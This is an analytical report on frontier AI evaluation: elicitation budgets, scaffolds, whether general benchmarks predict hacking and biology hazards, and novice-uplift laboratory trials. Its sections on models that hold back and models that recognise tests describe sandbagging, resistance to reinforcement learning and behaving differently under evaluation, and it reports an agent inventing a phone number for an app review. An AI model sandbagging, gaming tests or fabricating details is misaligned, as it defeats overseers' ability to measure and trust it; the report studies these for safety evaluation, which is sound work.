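More elicitation effort doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat its scaffold in 50.7 percent of samples with both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent with both running GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million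 also barely changed the result. Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited published research, report that METR found in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks. Newer models may need less help from a scaffold, though the two results involve different tasks and different changes to elicitation.

Findings differ even on a single benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that xAI used, rose with spending, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on defensive security tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a negligible gain on Cybench for one model, although that model had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. That is a reason to try a larger budget, but the model may have been stuck on those tasks anyway.

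AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues tested a version of this by telling models whether each answer was right in half of the runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, when a problem counted as solved if any answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

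This scoring suits hacking fairly well, since an attacker usually learns quickly whether a break-in worked and can try again. It suits laboratory work less well, because a novice who follows bad advice about growing a virus may lose days before finding out, and can't try 999 versions. The same elicitation method could therefore give a realistic estimate for one threat and an inflated one for another.

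### Published research that tests weaker set-ups

Regulators who rely on academic studies may see much lower scores than elicited models would get. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law and education. It measured how far each paper's models were behind the best one available at the time, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart by Anthropic.

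Most papers don't say when the testing took place, so the dates are usually estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The size of the gap across the whole literature is therefore uncertain, though it is in the same direction. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode said whether the mode was on.

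Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many under-elicited their models or would have reached a different conclusion with better methods. But their audit shows that readers often lack the information to judge. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models.

### When to stop

A model that fails a task might have passed with a larger budget, more tools or more work by the testers, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding these. AISI therefore recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

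McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the limit:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of points the score would gain from ten times the budget if it kept rising at the same rate. A model that improved from 40 to 43 percent over the last doubling would have a g of about 10. The researchers treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models they examined still had a g above 1 at 50 million tokens. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on larger simulated networks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

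A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the method used. The curve can also flatten because the test allows too few turns or the model loses track of its earlier work, and a better scaffold might make it rise again.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by the same amount. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If this pattern continued, going from 50 million to 1 billion tokens would add as much success as going from 2.5 million to 50 million, since both are twentyfold increases. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a run at 1 billion might cost about $200. An attacker could easily afford a few such runs, but testers would have to pay for many more, because they need several attempts at each of many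 tasks.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these experiments, proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, much of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The most economical budget is the one in between where cost per success is lowest. That is a sensible limit if the concern is profit-seeking criminals, but a government determined to break into one network would spend more.

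The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail five independent attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Tailored suites can also become saturated, just as standard benchmarks do. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even at 2.5 million tokens. Once models reach that level, testers can't find further capability by doing more elicitation on the same tasks.

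So reporting that a model "cannot" do something overstates the result. An accurate report would state that the model failed five attempts at each task, and would give the budget, the tools, and the number of weeks spent on elicitation.

### What a low score can rule out

Redwood Research sets out what must be true for a low score on a proxy task to put an upper limit on how dangerous a model is. The argument has to cover both people who try to misuse the model and the possibility that the model behaves differently outside the test.

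When the attackers are human, the argument depends mainly on how closely the test team matches the attackers it represents, and that match holds only while the model and the available methods stay the same.

It is harder to rule out that the model will perform better in use than it did in testing. A model might sandbag, avoid harmful tasks even after being trained to be helpful, or imitate how a person would do a task when another method would work better. General training to follow instructions should remove habits that appear in many situations, as long as the training includes some dangerous requests. It might not remove sandbagging that occurs only in a few important tests.

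A developer then has two options. The first is to argue that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely, perhaps because the model can't devise the strategy, or because its scores fit the trend of earlier models and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. According to the essay, models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging when it was published, but this would need fresh evidence for every new generation.

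The other option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if the model would also underperform during training, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty changes its behaviour. Each condition can fail. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train on only five, and the model might hold back only on one of the others. People may be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best strategy. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as humans did, so training an agent to copy the humans could make it worse. Very rare underperformance also has little effect on training, but it still matters if a single success is enough to cause harm.

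Redwood Research concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question". It suggests testing this by building models that underperform in a known way and seeing whether elicitation recovers their ability.

### Models that hold back

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an experiment of this sort at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team trained five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, which is known as sandbagging, and three did their best but had distracting quirks. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell which were which, without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the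 models, it classified two correctly.

The team was much better at restoring performance than at telling why it had been low. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been holding back. This ambiguity matters little when judging whether a model has dangerous abilities, because testers need the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one, and an attacker with a copy of the model could fine-tune it too. The higher score would overstate the danger mainly if users can reach the model only through the developer's servers and can't train it.

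Fine-tuning worked only when the demonstration came from the same test. Training on other tests failed, and so did training the models not to refuse. Testers would therefore need a correct solution to the task, and for some dangerous tasks they may not have one or may not want to write it down. The experiment also used tests with clear right answers and sandbaggers made from a single base model. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that hold back for reasons of their own could be harder to fix. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, failed to raise the low scores on biosecurity and AI research tasks of models that researchers had built to resist it.

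In both studies, researchers had made the models hold back. The results show that testers could miss sandbagging, but not how often commercial models do it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model has to recognise a test before it can treat the test differently from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. The results are given as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

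Part of this recognition may come from the mix of tasks. Ordinary chats made up 76 percent of the tests and 56 percent of the real use, and the rest were longer tasks in which a model acts as an agent. A model that called every chat a test and every agent task real use would score about 0.60. The mix therefore leaves much of the recognition unexplained, but a carefully disguised test might be harder to spot than the average one in the collection.

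Researchers also measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests. These counts are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was aligned with its developer's aims, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

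That case concerned how a model behaves, and the consequences for tests of ability are less direct. Recognising a hacking test lowers a model's score only if the model then deliberately underperforms, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether models do this. Recognition can also raise a score if the model uses it to cheat.

### Cost, comparison and discretion

The obvious objection to tailored elicitation is its cost. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. That is much less than it costs to train a leading model, but a lot for a small company. Computing may cost less than the skilled people needed to build realistic tasks and read the failures. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550. Testing each model for a month would also take up most of the year for a company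 that released one every six or seven weeks, as xAI did for a while.

A second difficulty is comparing results. As *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out, a published score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so two teams that each use their own best scaffold can't fairly compare their models. McFadyen and colleagues respond by giving every model the same scaffold and budget. But the same set-up may bring out more of one model's ability than another's. In METR's preliminary tests of two scaffolds, Opus 4.5 did better with one and GPT-5 with the other. Li and colleagues found that questions which brought out one model's awareness of tests could work little better than chance on another. A common set-up is fairer for ranking models, but the best result from any reasonable set-up is more relevant to deciding whether one model is dangerous. Testers can publish both.

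There is some evidence that results stay similar when the method changes. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But those margins can be very wide, such as the range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The most serious objection to tailored elicitation is that testers have too much freedom. They choose the budget, when to stop and which failures count as bugs. When METR compared scaffolds, it found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces, and it rescored them. Rescoring was right, but a tester who wanted a low or high score could influence the result by choosing how long to look for such errors.

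Testers can remove some of this freedom by fixing the budget and the scoring in advance, keeping the scored tasks hidden from the people doing the elicitation, and letting outsiders audit the runs. Under METR's protocol, if testers need to be 95 percent confident that a model is below a threshold, they must repeat the tasks until the margin of error lies entirely below it, or treat the model as above it. AISI asks its researchers to report failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones.

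The rules are hardest to keep when a model crosses a threshold. METR often recommends pausing to build better tests at that point, but it warned that developers would be under pressure to design the new tests to give the result they want. Outside testers are not fully independent either. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this, and it is not evidence that OpenAI changed the findings. Checking a tailored result also requires the tasks and the records of the runs, which testers often keep private so that later models can't train on them, whereas anyone could see from two public documents that xAI had missed its own limit.

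## How much of a tailored result does general capability already predict?

A month of expert testing is hard to justify if a developer could have predicted the result from a few ordinary benchmarks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers already make such predictions. They compare a new model with one they have already judged safe, using tests of mathematics, science and problem-solving that correlate with performance in specialised fields. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can judge it safe on that basis alone. METR's template for companies behind the frontier is based on the same assumption, that dangerous skills rise with general ability.

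### Testing the assumption

Researchers test this by giving each model a general score and a hazard score, then correlating the two across many models. The general score often comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this sum, called the *first principal component*, captures much of that variation.

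A formula's predictions can correlate highly with the scores of the models it was built from and still fail on the next one, so researchers hold some models back, predict their scores and measure the error. For safety decisions, it is best to hold back the newest models, because developers need predictions for models newer than the data. Even a correlation of 0.9, which accounts for 81 percent of the variance, leaves a typical prediction error 44 percent as large as the standard deviation of scores across models (√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44).

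### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely general capability correlates with scores on WMDP, the quiz on knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 70.8 percent of the variation, as a general capability score. Its rank correlation with hazardous knowledge was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because Ren and colleagues counted more hazardous knowledge as a worse score.) Ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average. Training computation, which they could estimate for 21 of the models, predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did, with correlations from 0.830 to 0.911.

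So for these models, a WMDP score added little information beyond a general capability score. But WMDP is the kind of test most likely to give this result. It is a multiple-choice quiz, like several of the benchmarks behind the general score, and it doesn't require a model to carry out any task. The models also ranged in size from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and almost any test of knowledge would rank those two correctly. Ren and colleagues did not try to predict scores for models outside the sample.

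General ability is much worse at predicting whether a model will refuse, so a general score can't replace a test of safeguards, though it might replace a knowledge quiz. Ren and colleagues found weak negative correlations, between −0.28 and −0.43, with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous options, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their user ratings. Even within chemical and biological hazards, *FUSE* found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 among knowledge, resistance to harmful requests and severity of answers across 12 models.

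### Predicting later models

Forecasting research has done more to test predictions on new models. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced "observational scaling laws", which predict a model's performance from its scores on existing benchmarks instead of details of its training. They found that one principal component explained about 80 percent of the variance in benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted a curve to the oldest and predicted the performance of the next group, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. They left the target benchmark out of the general capability score to avoid using a benchmark to predict itself.

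| What they used to predict a model's score | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First principal component of other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Rating from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Training computation | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Scores on other benchmarks predicted results better than training computation did, the measure that legislators chose. But all six target benchmarks were ordinary tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so the prediction errors might be larger for hazardous skills. Some test periods were as short as two months.

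Pimpale and colleagues then forecast a dangerous skill, hacking. They ran 17 models on Cybench and projected future scores from release dates and user ratings. Their best guess was that models with good elicitation would reach 90 percent in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, as having essentially saturated Cybench. If that means about 90 percent, models reached that score about eight months before the best guess, at the very start of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out gains from extra computing at test time. General ability may also have risen faster than they expected, so the error doesn't show that hacking ability outpaced it.

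They also show that a general score can be accurate for one set-up but understate what the model can do with a better one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one. A prediction fitted to scores from weak set-ups will reproduce this elicitation gap.

Newer work predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two numbers per model reproduce most of the pattern in a public 84-by-133 table of scores. Its method can't reliably predict scores for a model whose mix of strengths has no close match in the table. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks of how well models act as agents. The researchers hid half of each system's scores, predicted them from the rest, and could predict one benchmark from another to within about 6 points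 out of 100.

Whether a 6-point error is acceptable depends on the decision. On the virology quiz, an error that size would be almost as large as the range of scores among xAI's four strongest models, which scored between 54 and 61 percent. But it wouldn't matter to a regulator checking whether those models exceeded 15 percent. Filling in randomly missing scores is also easier than forecasting, because the table usually contains other models from the same period.

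### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimated these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so models that never took the same test can be compared. Gringras and Salahshoor used the published index to measure how far research papers lagged, and they list its inputs as benchmarks of coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet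 scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues checked the capability estimates against METR's time horizons, which come from a much more laborious set of tests. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models and predicted the time horizons of the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means that guessing the average would have been more accurate. This is some of the best evidence that a composite that takes little effort can provide much of the information from a laborious suite, and it supports using a composite rather than a cut-off on any one test. But Ho and colleagues chose the held-back models at random, so they did not test whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones.

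Their formula converts the capability index, C, into a predicted time horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the index, so the longest predicted horizon among them was only about twice the shortest (e^0.74 ≈ 2.1), whereas a year of progress at the frontier multiplied the predicted horizon by more than seven.

Researchers have used the same method to build separate indices for hazards. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a cyber index, and SecureBio publishes a "Bio Capabilities Index". Nobody appears to have published a correlation between either of these and the general index, although it would show fairly directly how much the specialised tests add.

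### When a strong correlation misleads about one model

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose eight models have these invented scores:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 152 | 154 | 156 |
| Hazard score (%) | 10 | 20 | 36 | 28 | 58 | 44 | 70 | 54 |

The correlation between the index and the hazard score is 0.90 across all eight models but only 0.17 among the top four, E to H. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The predictions for the top four are no less accurate than the one for D, but these models are so close in general ability that the errors are larger than the differences the index could explain. A line fitted to all eight models predicts hazard scores of 52 to 58 percent for the top four, while their real scores run from 44 to 70. With a cut-off of 60 percent,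 all four would be predicted to fall below it, although G's real score is above it. The predictions would still put A and B on the correct side, since both are far from the cut-off.

The Grok results contain a similar pattern, though five models are far too few to establish it. The correlation between the models' virology and Cybench scores is 0.67. Without Grok Code Fast 1, the weakest of the five, the correlation falls to about −0.1.

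The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks on Epoch AI's site is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But Epoch also warns that some of these benchmarks cover models from many years. Time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost anything. Rankings may differ between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

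Developers also train their models for different purposes. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the same split in a larger analysis. Its first component, general capability, explains about half the variance in scores. A much weaker second component is highest for models that are good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. The 2024 studies found that general capability explained more of the variance, 70 and 80 percent, but the benchmarks and the treatment of missing scores differ too much to show that the share has declined.

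Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve everything a model does, or the skills may be separate and scores may rise together only because customers want many skills and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, and the second component is only slight evidence for separate skills. The difference matters a great deal for dangerous abilities because, if the skills are separate, a general score predicts hacking ability only as long as developers keep training hacking, or something close to it, along with everything else. A small company that trained a model mainly on hacking could then produce a dangerous model with a modest general score. A developer that removed hazardous biology from its training data could produce a model with a high general score but little dangerous ability in biology.

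The Frontier Model Forum warns that models with similar general results can differ in a narrow area of risk. Tests that cover only ordinary subjects can miss such a difference. The Forum adds that a model with a new ability useful in a biology laboratory may need thorough testing even if its general scores are below the frontier.

Trends can also break. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in its cyber index, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and AISI has found that recent models exceeded its forecasts for hacking. These results don't show that the models are more dangerous than their general ability implies. Mythos Preview may have been just as far ahead on everything else, in which case a general score would have given the same warning. Checking this would require measuring how far the model is from both the cyber trend and the general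 trend.

### Faults that benchmarks share

Nearly all of these studies compare tests with other tests, so they can't detect an error that affects both. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks have such errors in both directions. Benchmarks overstate ability because a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained on, and because real work is messier than a test. They understate it because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a website that blocks automated visitors, and because testers can't afford a large budget for each of several hundred tasks. If developers train on tasks that resemble both the general tests and the hacking tests, scores on both will rise together and the correlation will look strong, whether or not real hacking ability improves.

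Kapoor and colleagues propose *open-world evaluations* as a complement. Testers give an agent one long task, usually in a real setting, let people help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and read the records closely instead of computing an average. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The testers also found in the records that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on tokens for development and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished the review.

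Few benchmarks would have tested the forms, the privacy policy and the wait for approval. Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed earlier similar experiments and found that agents could sustain long programming projects but were still unreliable at using a computer through its screen. One general score would hide that difference. But a single success shows that an agent can complete a task without showing how often it would. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that results can vary more between runs than between agents. The method therefore can't rank models or supply enough data points for a correlation.

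It is also much harder to use for serious hazards, because nobody can let an agent attack a hospital to see whether it succeeds. The proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to estimate uplift from benchmark scores avoids that problem. They write it as a weighted sum:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits past trials. They expect the useful benchmarks to differ between biology and hacking. A formula with five benchmarks has five weights to estimate, so researchers would need trials of considerably more than five models to fit it and then test it on separate models. Trials that mix several models, like the one by Hong and colleagues, can't be used for this.

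## Do biology scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with mid-2025 models did far better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues did not find a similar advantage in their trial of laboratory work. A biology score is useful as a warning only if it predicts what people can do in a laboratory, so it matters why the two results differ.

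### The virology quiz

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test from troubleshooting questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* lists 322 questions and *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279, so developers may not all be using the same version. The human baseline of 22 percent comes from about three dozen leading virologists, who each answered part of the test. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

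The all-or-nothing marking has a large effect on these scores. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently. That person gets the whole question right with probability

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

Someone who is right about each statement 90 percent of the time gets all five right about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The latest models score between 55 and 61 percent, which Hindustan Times compares with teams of the top human virologists. Under these assumptions, such a model is right about each statement about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for a single expert. That is a real advantage, but it is smaller than it looks from the raw scores.

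The quiz also measures how well a model answers an expert's questions, which virologists wrote in technical language with the relevant details included. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask, leave out the detail that matters, or fail to notice when an answer is wrong. A companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Its subject matter is closer to the threat, but it uses the same format and so has the same limitation.

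### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of tasks, including the virology quiz. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the quiz-style questions. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer tasks, each under only one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a virology question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

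The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to over 17 percent with them. That is a ratio of about 3.4, which differs from 4.16 because the reported figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). This matters when comparing the result with the laboratory trial, whose main results are ratios of success rates.

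The ratio of about 5.4 on the virology quiz is sensitive to small changes because the internet-only score, 5.1 percent, is so close to zero. A person guessing blindly at a question with four statements would be right one time in 16, or about 6 percent, and less often with more statements. The study used 60 virology questions, so 5.1 percent amounts to about three right answers. Three more right answers would have halved the ratio. The models still clearly helped, since the novices who had them did better than the experts, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

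Long-form virology, a design exercise in several parts, was the only set of tasks on which models did not improve novices' scores. Novices with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no difference. They suspect that they gave participants too much information, because everyone received the published paper describing the method and had to interpret it but not find it. The models did not receive the paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, some models refused to help, and only about 15 people did the task. The lack of a gain is interesting because the task resembles laboratory planning more than the quiz does, but the result is weak evidence that models can't help with such planning.

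Another reason to expect a smaller effect in the laboratory is that a novice can match a model's quiz score by copying its answers. Zhang and colleagues found signs that many people did roughly this: 80.5 percent of those with models reported getting direct answers to key questions, and their written responses had the long, list-filled style of a language model. Participants were also overconfident. When those with models said they were completely sure, they were right about 45 percent of the time. In a laboratory, a person might spend a week acting on a wrong answer that would lose them one mark on a quiz.

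### Novices at a laboratory bench

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers stated the goal of each task but supplied no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

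Four people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five without. For each task, the table shows the success rate of the group with models divided by that of the group without, so a number above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Task | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
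| DNA assembly (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Their advantage in cell culture became statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted only participants who attended nearly all the sessions. That comparison is less reliable, because the people who stay in a study may differ between the groups.

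The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of participants reached each step in the group with models than in the group without, except for the final step of DNA assembly. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, accordingly describes signs of modest help but no large effect.

### What nine successes can and can't rule out

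If three more people with models had completed the core sequence, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. Because three people out of 153 could have reversed the result, it doesn't show that the models were useless.

The researchers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to finish. About 75 people in each group would have given a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

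The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model lets difficulty and the effect of having AI vary by task, and skill vary by participant, but it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. Plentiful results from cell culture can then inform the estimate for a task that few people completed. For a typical task like these five, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5 percent probability that the true effect is above 1.

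The interval includes a drop of a quarter, no effect, and an improvement of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it depends on the assumption that help with one task is informative about help with another. If cell culture is unusual, the estimate is too high for the other tasks. I trust the upper end of the interval more than the middle.

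 The upper end makes a fourfold or fivefold improvement in the laboratory unlikely for models of that generation.

### Bad plans and clumsy hands

A natural explanation is that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. The original results for DNA assembly seemed to fit this explanation. Participants had to choose the right fragments from a supplied set, choose a method for joining them, and then carry it out. Of the 60 participants with access to models who requested any materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 who requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task.

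In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many people had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. They therefore counted again, based on the fragments each person used in the last attempt.

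| Stage of DNA assembly, group with models | People remaining | People lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials succeeded, or 21 percent. On the new count, it is 12 of 29, or 41 percent. Of the 65 people who failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed in carrying it out. Choosing fragments requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues call it a purely computational step and found that the models often gave incorrect advice about it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

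The 41 percent is an upper estimate of how often the novices would have succeeded at the laboratory work with a workable plan. People who chose the right fragments may have been more careful in general, and some of those with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is 32 percent of the group, compared with about 18 percent of the internet group, a ratio of roughly 1.75. Better advice on this step could have turned a slight disadvantage into a noticeable benefit, but even under this favourable assumption, the gain would have been much smaller than the fivefold gain on the virology quiz.

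The recount covers only the group with models. Measuring the harm from bad advice would also require the same count for the internet group, which may have chosen the wrong fragments just as often. Hong and colleagues report that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that figure has the same flaw that the recount exposed. The evidence shows that the models failed to prevent many bad plans, but it is weaker evidence that the models caused them.

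### Two readings of tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people find hard to write down or teach, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If it is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, text-based scores could keep rising without much change in the danger. The trial partly supports this view. Seventeen people had a workable plan for DNA assembly but still failed. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn techniques such as sterile handling better from a demonstration than from text. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells.

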